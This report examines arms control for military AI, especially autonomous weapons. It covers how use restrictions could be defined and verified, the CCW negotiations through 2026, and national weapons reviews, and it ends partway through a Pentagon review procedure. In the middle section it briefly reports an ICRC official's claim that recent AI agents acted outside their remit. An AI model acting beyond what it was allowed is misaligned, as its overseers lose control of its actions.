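# Arms control agreements on uses of AI, and the difficulty of defining and verifying their safety standards

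## What an agreement on AI uses would restrict, and what verification means

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, possession or use of weapons, or of certain features of them. Its modern history begins with the weapons of the industrial age. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count more than 15 meetings between 1868 and 1938 at which the leading military powers discussed limits on weapons and methods of war, including poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties that capped some classes of nuclear missiles and abolished others. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use these treaties as a model for what states should now attempt with artificial intelligence, although the latest of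 them, New START, expired in February 2026.

States have been discussing arms control agreements on uses of AI, especially for weapons that could choose and attack a target without human approval. The recurring difficulties are defining exactly what a state would give up and verifying from outside whether it has done so.

### Inputs, systems and uses

Past treaties have restricted weapons at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep most states from acquiring the underlying technology. The ban on anti-personnel mines forbids making and stockpiling the mines but doesn't restrict the technology. New START capped the number of weapons each side could keep. Other rules govern only how armies may use a weapon in war. The options for AI are to limit the inputs, the systems or the uses.

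The main input is compute, meaning the specialised chips that AI needs and the calculation done on them. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that run for weeks, and chips are physical goods that a government can count and refuse to sell. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. That was one country's trade rule, but a treaty could cover the same chips. But running a finished model to get an answer or an action, which is called inference, takes far less compute than training it, as Lamberth and Scharre explain. A limit on chips therefore does little to restrict a model that already exists, and even less to restrict a small one.

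A limit on systems forbids or restricts a kind of weapon, in this case autonomous weapons, which once activated can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have written such limits before. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so the test is the purpose of the design rather than the laser's power.

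A use restriction limits what AI may be used for, not which AI anyone may build. The old law of submarine warfare had this form. Submarines were legal, but before sinking a merchant ship they had to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard. The rule did not last. Germany at first tried to follow it in the First World War, but found that surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like this that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. They also think a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, which leaves mostly the less durable kind of rule.

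### One drone, one setting

A hypothetical small drone illustrates the difficulty. It carries one munition and a camera feeding a model that recognises military vehicles. When the model finds a match, the drone sends the picture by radio to an operator, who approves or refuses the strike. If the radio link fails, for instance because the enemy jams it, the drone breaks off and flies home unless a software setting is on, in which case it strikes the best match it has found.

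The drone attacks as an autonomous weapon when the setting is on and as a remote-controlled weapon with a smart camera when it is off. The airframe, chip, munition and trained model are the same in both cases, and the only difference may be a single value in a configuration file.

States could write very different commitments about this drone. The clauses below are illustrations.

| Type of commitment | Sample clause | Consequence for the drone |
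|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | "No party shall carry out an attack in which a machine alone selects the target." | The setting stays off in every operation. |
| Limit on place and time | "An autonomous weapon shall operate only inside a declared area without civilians, and for at most 30 minutes." | The setting may be on, inside a map boundary and under a timer. |
| Required human approval | "An operator shall approve each strike after seeing a current image of the target." | The setting stays off, and an approval based on an old or blurred picture is also a breach. |
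| Required testing or reliability | "In trials before fielding, the system shall mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters." | The setting may be on if the drone passes. |
| Information exchange | "Each party shall report every year which of its weapons can attack without approval." | The state reports that the setting exists and may use it freely. |

Most of these have real advocates. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) lists proposals for design standards, bans on applications, limits on the decisions that AI may take, and rules on how thoroughly a state must test. The approval clause is one version of human judgement and control, the disputed requirement that people keep a sufficient say over a weapon's use and effects. The testing clause is a safety standard, a commitment that a system will meet a stated level of testing, reliability or human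 control before and during use. Even information exchange can count as arms control. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) starts from a list by the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat that runs from abolishing weapons to building confidence through openness. Diplomats call steps of the latter kind confidence-building measures, which do not require any agreed limit on weapons.

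The clauses address different objections to the drone. The testing clause allows a state that has built an excellent recognition model to let the drone strike on its own, while the ban forbids this however good the model is. The testing clause can therefore satisfy someone who objects to machines killing by mistake, but not someone who objects to machines making the decision at all.

A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would also be hard to apply to a drone with a setting that lets it strike without human approval. The definition above depends on what a weapon *can* do, and a drone with the setting off can strike without approval moments after someone switches it on. Under a strict reading, the ban would cover the drone whether the setting is on or off, while under a loose reading it would not cover the drone until its first unapproved strike.

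### What verification means, and how much is enough

In arms control, verification means collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. This definition closely follows the wording of the United Nations (2007) panel of government experts, which its American, Russian and Chinese members all accepted. The inspected state is the party that must show it complies, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks.

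Software engineers use "verification" to mean something else. In SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, it means showing that a system satisfies its specified requirements. An engineer could verify that the drone strikes on its own whenever the setting is on and the link is down, and never otherwise. Even if the drone passed, an army that sent it out with the setting on would still be breaking a ban. The engineer also usually has the code and the owner's help, while the treaty verifier has to allow for an owner who wants to mislead.

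Verification starts with the text of the treaty, because a verifier has to know what to look for. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but had no agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each side declared whatever number it chose, and neither could confirm the other's figure, even though both had spent decades learning to count warheads.

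Even a well-drafted treaty leaves some risk of undetected cheating, so governments need a standard for how much risk they will accept. The usual one comes from Paul Nitze, a Reagan administration arms control adviser and negotiator. He gave it in Senate hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes his standard: if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any "militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adopts nearly the same test and adds that complete certainty is neither achievable nor necessary.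 Even a modest chance of being caught deters some cheats.

The INF Treaty's record shows that Nitze's test is more forgiving than it may sound. American officials charged the Soviet Union with six violations. In one, two missiles that should have been removed were still at a base. Over the same period, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, which could have carried 3,154 warheads. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on treaty ratification for the Senate, attributed the six violations mostly to sloppiness and disputes over procedure, and found none militarily significant. A seventh case is more troubling, because the Soviet Union had passed 72 missiles of a banned type to three East European allies, and the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. So missiles can go undetected too, even under a treaty with inspectors on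 the ground.

The test also requires considerable judgement. UNIDIR points out that what counts as militarily significant depends on the weapons and on whether the parties are enemies or friends. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added the requirement that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger.

### Why the drone is harder to check than a missile

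Cold War negotiators could rely on missiles and bombers being large objects. Where the 1979 SALT II treaty put different limits on similar bombers, it required the bombers to have differences that a satellite could see. The INF Treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. They argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that independent experts could take and check against an objective standard.

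Inspectors cannot detect the drone's setting from outside the way they can detect neutrons from nuclear material. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, since the sensors may be visible but the algorithm is not. An inspector could read the software, but Mittelsteadt warns that it will contain long stretches produced by machine learning that even talented engineers cannot decipher. The inspected state also has reason to refuse access, because an enemy could study the same code for weaknesses.

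The breadth of the technology is another difficulty. UNIDIR notes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single specimen proves a violation, and this was one reason the INF negotiators chose a complete ban. That is not an option for image recognition, which has countless civilian uses and many military ones that nobody proposes to forbid. A clause banning all AI would also fail, because states do not agree on what counts as AI.

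The worst problem for verification is probably how quickly a state could break the agreement. Building extra missiles takes time and factories that attract attention, but a state could set its drones to strike without human approval after the inspectors have left. Under Nitze's test, one drone with the wrong setting has no military significance, but fifty thousand switched over by a software update the night before an offensive might well have it, and the verifier would have hours to notice.

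But if the other side owns similar drones, it can switch them over just as quickly, by the next morning, which removes most of the advantage. An agreement passes Nitze's test if a state can respond in time to deny the cheat a benefit, so one between two well-armed rivals might pass with rather poor detection. This helps much less if the agreement was meant to protect civilians, since a second army of drones striking on their own does nothing for the people the first one hit. Whether a use restriction on AI is "verifiable enough" therefore depends partly on its purpose.

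The United Nations panel recommended that states define their commitments so that verification can work, but added that where they judge this impossible, they may wish to proceed by other means. Governments and analysts disagree about how to use that latitude. Some want binding limits on particular uses, starting with autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty framework whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Others answer that the law of war already applies to these weapons, and would rely on voluntary commitments and on legal review, in which each state examines for itself whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Still others would leave weapons aside and write rules for the data centres where developers train the largest models, because inspectors can at least find a building and count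 the chips in it. The underlying questions are whether anyone can define the key terms tightly enough to bind a reluctant state, whether tests can measure safety, whether inspectors can check compliance without learning too much, and whether an agreement that nobody can verify restrains anyone.

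## The case for binding limits on particular uses

Governments and organisations that want binding limits on military AI have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Most want a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The best-known advocates are António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war; and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for such limits since 2013. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a short paper by Stop Killer Robots for governments, counts 130 countries that have declared support for a binding instrument.

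### What the treaty would forbid and allow

Since 2021, the ICRC has promoted a scheme under which states would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes the two prohibited kinds. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee or control, such as weapons whose software keeps learning in the field. The second is anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to attack people directly.

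For everything else, the ICRC's 2021 position proposes four limits. The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. It may operate only for a limited time, over a limited area and on a limited scale. Armies may use it only in some situations, for example where no civilians are present. A person must supervise it and be able to intervene or switch it off in time.

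The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats the reason for these limits, which is that the user of such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where. An officer who sends out a weapon to look for anything shaped like a tank can't say in advance what it will hit, but can know that a particular valley will have no civilian traffic for the next twenty minutes. That knowledge doesn't help if the weapon can search a whole province for a whole day.

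With its setting switched on, the hypothetical drone could meet some of the scheme's requirements. Its targets are military objects, and a timer and a map boundary could satisfy the limits on time and area. But the drone strikes alone only when its operator can no longer reach it, so nobody could call it off, and the supervision requirement would probably rule the setting out. If the army retrained the same model to recognise soldiers, the ban on anti-personnel weapons would apply however short the timer was.

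Stop Killer Robots wants much the same structure, but it would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control instead of the ICRC's "unpredictable" category. States' positions vary more. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where Austria asked for a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

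### Why they want new law

The main argument for binding limits concerns the protection of civilians. The law of war already requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. These requirements call for judgements about a particular attack in particular circumstances. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make those judgements before knowing what it will attack or when, and existing law does not specify how far in advance is too far. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the ICRC told the expert group in March 2026 that a new text should clarify how the existing rules apply to these weapons and add specific measures, as well as restating the rules.

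Machine error makes the problem worse. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, told Excélsior that people tolerate technology's mistakes in daily life, but that a mistake on a battlefield can kill. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, said regulation had become urgent because recent AI agents had acted outside their remit.

Russia argues the opposite. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war exists to prevent. That may prove true of some systems, and the ICRC's first prohibition wouldn't cover a weapon that was accurate and predictable. But accuracy wouldn't exempt a weapon from the second prohibition, which covers machines that target people. The objection to those machines is largely ethical. Guterres told the Security Council in 2025, "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death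 decisions," and Stop Killer Robots quoted him to governments that autumn. Greater accuracy wouldn't resolve that objection, and accident statistics won't convince a government that doesn't share its premise.

The UN human rights office raised a separate concern about accountability before the November conference. If the drone destroyed a school bus, it could be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the operator didn't choose the bus and the programmer didn't know about it. Limits on time and area would help somewhat, because a commander who let the weapon run past its time limit would have personally broken a rule, whatever the weapon hit.

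The arguments from escalation and spread concern international security. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution that warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the passage. The reasoning is that leaders will start fights more readily when they risk no soldiers, and that two autonomous forces could respond to each other faster than officers can intervene. Both claims are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning about how such forces would behave than on recorded cases.

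Campaigners point out that these weapons are fairly cheap to make and can spread quickly. The UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations will find them ever easier to get, according to an explainer by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. This argument looks the weakest, since armed groups do not sign treaties and a small recognition model is easy to copy. A ban would help only to the extent that such groups depend on what states build, sell or lose.

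It is uncertain how far the weapons have already spread. The ICRC calls them "already a reality". Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a given strike. Advocates of binding limits see this as a reason to act quickly, before armies come to rely on the weapons.

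### The charge that nobody could verify it

Advocates of a treaty seldom answer this objection directly. The coalition's August 2026 paper to governments never uses the word "verification" and argues from norms instead. It says states should make law "to protect key norms and principles" and to reassert rule-making as a way of handling international problems. If some states refuse, it says, those that still value international law should go ahead without them. On this view, a treaty works by setting a standard for how a respectable army behaves. That standard would affect training manuals, procurement contracts and the operations that allies are willing to join. These effects don't require inspectors, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has none.

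Supporters could also reply that the treaty's purpose is humanitarian, while Nitze's test suits treaties meant to keep two rivals in balance. An army is bound not to shoot prisoners even if its enemy does, so one side's violation does not make a humanitarian rule pointless for the other.

But armies rarely lose battles because they spare prisoners. An army may lose many drones, and perhaps the battle, if it keeps an operator in charge of every strike while the enemy jams its radio links and uses drones that strike without an operator. The appeal to norms is therefore most convincing for weapons that armies can do without, and armies may need autonomous drones.

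### How states reached a common text

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, moved the talks into a group of governmental experts in 2017, and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. After that the talks stalled. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the consensus rule, saying that India, Israel, Russia and the United States exploited it to block proposals for a treaty. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

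That autumn, the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. The committee stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The CCW's parties then gave their expert group a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding.

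The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and worked through a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Its members disagreed most sharply over the human role. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia found it subjective and open to differing interpretations, and the United States said that the law of war contained no such requirement.

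In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella compares this with a dispute in Washington a few weeks earlier, when the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop its ban on using its model for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Pakistan replied to similar objections that states should judge a safeguard by whether it could meet the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording appeared in older law.

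Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. In November 2025, a working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. The list included France, Germany and Pakistan, so support was no longer limited to states without serious armed forces. By the end of the March session, the number had passed 70.

The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. These non-binding elements contain a definition of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. In August, the ICRC had asked states to keep the draft's definition and prohibitions intact, calling the definition essential and warning against any reduction in its scope (ICRC, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted on changes to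 provisions with wide support, and the final version dropped, among other things, references to reliability and to predictability, on which the ICRC's first prohibition depends.

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Austria still accepted the result as a basis for negotiation, as did Human Rights Watch.

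The same meeting shows why the objectors did not want to go further:

- Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.
- The United States avoided the question of a treaty. It asked for several more years, more meeting days, subgroups for legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
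- India warned against stigmatising new technologies or hampering legitimate research, and reminded the others that states live in "different security realities".
- China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone and gave no view on what it should contain.

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

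By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agrees. The 70 parties would form that majority if they all agreed to a conference. Panama told the September meeting that this route was worth exploring.

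However, Article 8 also provides that such a conference shall adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Objectors could therefore claim a right to veto the protocol when it comes up for adoption. A government that is willing to negotiate when every state agrees to do so may also be unwilling to outvote the United States and Russia.

### The New York vote and the Geneva conference

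In early October 2026 the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted a binding one within a year. On 29 October the First Committee approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China deliberately keeps its position ambiguous by supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

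The total had hardly changed since 2023, but the request had become much stronger, and nearly all of the supporters stayed. India no longer voted against, while the United States, which had not been one of the five opponents in 2023, now did. Assembly resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate, so the decision whether to negotiate still lay with the CCW.

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

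Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They worked informally all week and could not review the convention, which was the meeting's purpose. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his account of the last night to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and the verb "negotiate" was also removed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

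Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia, Israel and other large arms producers opposed them, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. One diplomat from the pro-treaty side called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters, including Anews, that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

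The new mandate is real, if slow, progress, so "dead end" is a little too harsh. The old mandate covered *elements* of an instrument and barred prejudging its nature. The new one covers an instrument and requires the experts to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a protocol. But every state that objected in November will still have a veto in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives any of them a reason to change its mind.

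States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, either through the General Assembly or on their own, as a group of governments did in the Oslo Process that produced the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Rauf thinks the committed states are increasingly prepared to do this if the CCW remains blocked. South Africa, which wants negotiations, has cautioned that a separate process would split the membership. A treaty made that way could include the anti-personnel ban and the limits on time and area that the ICRC wants, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, and China might not either.

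### Narrow commitments between rivals

Two rivals can also settle a much narrower issue between themselves, without involving 126 other governments. On 16 November 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, the White House said that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the software that detects incoming missiles, the advice that reaches the president, and every conventional weapon. It was a statement made after a summit, with no treaty text, no definition of "human control" and no means of checking compliance. The two leaders were probably able to agree because neither has much to gain from handing the decision to a machine. Many of the dangers that experts describe arise before the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.,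 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" decision-making systems and lead to a hasty or misguided launch. The Lima statement would not rule out such a launch if a president ordered it in person.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a wider resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that integrate AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

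The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution even though they had promised, in a 2022 working paper for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. They are apparently willing to make this commitment voluntarily but object to the Assembly demanding it. The United States and Russia also voted that day against a resolution on military AI that would do little more than convene informal exchanges in Geneva.

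American and Chinese talks on AI added little in 2025. China's account of the leaders' meeting in Busan that October listed AI among several possible fields of cooperation. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned its next exchange for November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which is a confidence-building measure. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

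The leaders also wanted different things from the visit. President Donald Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of keeping AI always under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse.

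Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the American delegation in Geneva was resisting a mandate for binding rules. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the meeting. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but its report did not mention military decisions.

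If Bessent's account is right, this goes well beyond Lima because it covers conventional weapons. But if the drone strikes without an operator's approval, that seems to violate only the first of his two points, and perhaps not even that if switching the setting on beforehand counts as human involvement. It does not violate the second, because one drone hitting one truck is not a major military action.

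## The case for existing law, national reviews and voluntary commitments

The governments that kept the word "negotiate" out of the Geneva mandate accept that some uses of autonomous weapons are unlawful, but deny that a new treaty is needed to prohibit them. The law of war governs attacks and the people who order them, whatever the weapon, and it came to cover cruise missiles and remotely piloted aircraft without a separate treaty for either. An officer who sends the hypothetical drone over a market town with the setting on, without trying to learn who uses the road, breaches the existing duty to take feasible precautions. A new treaty would either repeat that duty or forbid some attacks that are lawful today, and armies would want good reasons to give those up.

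The Pentagon has turned this view into a purchasing rule. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The United States argues that no single rule could be right, in answer to the complaint that existing law sets no time limit on an attacker's judgements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate", the word American policy attaches to human judgement, a "flexible term" whose meaning varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves nobody time to approve each shot, and civilians are rarely in the way. A drone hunting lorries on a public road is a different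 case, because civilians are likely to be nearby. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the army that owns the weapon to decide what "appropriate" means in each case.

The objectors also argue that careful automation would spare civilians. Another American paper from 2018 said that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's current policy on AI in national security, also promises precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. A tired operator with three seconds to decide and a jammed video feed might well approve a strike on a bus that a good recognition model would have rejected. But there is little public evidence from combat on whether weapons that choose their own targets do better than people. A model that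 can reject the bus can also warn the operator, which the main treaty proposals would allow.

Another objection is that fixed definitions become outdated. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the drone is no longer the whole weapon, and that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should also count as a weapon system. A government can rewrite its own policy in months, while a treaty whose parties decide by consensus might take a decade to update. The Pentagon's experience suggests less cause for concern, though. When it revised its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023, it dropped the word "human" before "operator" and otherwise left the main sentence unchanged.

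The last argument is that rivals would cheat. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes American targeting doctrine that was revised in April 2026 and not released to the public. The doctrine says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A closed state could secretly switch its drones to full autonomy, while a government with auditors, a free press and military lawyers would find it hard to break a treaty quietly, so the treaty would mostly restrain the side that was going to behave better anyway.

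This is probably the objectors' best argument, at least against a treaty meant to keep two rivals in balance. Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who favors more regulation, conceded much of it in a 2023 paper for RSIS, a Singapore research school. Cleobury wrote that verification depends on openness, and that states rarely offer it when they distrust each other. But a rival that would cheat on a treaty is unlikely to keep a voluntary promise either, so the promise's only advantage is that the honest side can drop it more easily.

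### Russia, the United States and Turkey

Russia, the United States and Turkey oppose a treaty for somewhat different reasons. Russia mainly defends each state's freedom to decide what human control means. The United States has detailed rules and would like other armies to adopt similar ones, without a court or conference to enforce them. Of the three, only Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. American forces carry out such reviews under national policy.

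Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, is the most explicit about what it will not accept. In September 2026, hours before the expert group adopted its elements, the Turkish delegate read a list of conditions into the record, which an automatic United Nations transcript reproduces:

- The elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones.
- Where the text says "must", it describes duties that a state already has. Turkey would therefore review its weapons only as its own obligations require.
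- References to human judgement and control set no new standard, and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.
- Nothing in the report requires states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

Turkey added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, but was willing to join the consensus on a document that captured areas of agreement.

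The elements were non-binding, so the statement changes little in law. It matters more as notice to the diplomats who will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Turkey's objection, on record since before the talks began, would apply to any scheme in which inspectors read a drone's code.

### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". States organise these reviews differently, but the steps are broadly the same. Engineers give lawyers a description of the weapon, its intended targets and the test results. The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would by its nature cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military target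 and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, which the army writes into its manuals and orders.

The lawyers would have few concerns about the hypothetical drone with its setting off, but with it on they would need to know how often the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what weather and terrain. They might approve that mode only for areas without civilian traffic. If the manufacturer retrained the model a month later, the error rates they had relied on could be wrong, and someone would have to notice and send the drone back for another review.

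The results of a weapons review normally stay inside the defence ministry. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require a state to publish its reviews or show them to other parties, and the files contain classified performance data. Only a minority of the protocol's 170 or so parties are publicly known to have a standing review procedure, so in many countries it is unclear whether reviews take place.

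Speed is another concern. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. That gives them little time to question the test data for a gun that picks its own targets, though it may be plenty for a jammer or a net.

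### Directive 3000.09

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline was near. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, and the 2023 version remains in force until it does.

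Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, believe that the directive bans certain weapons. Lawfare, an American national security law publication, calls this a widespread misperception. It sets up a procedure, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lays out in full. For the drone, it would run roughly like this:

1. Officials decide whether the drone needs senior approval. Weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously are exempt. So are certain supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles that fire only at equipment, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.
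2. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. It must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. The three officials need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review as well.
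3. Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
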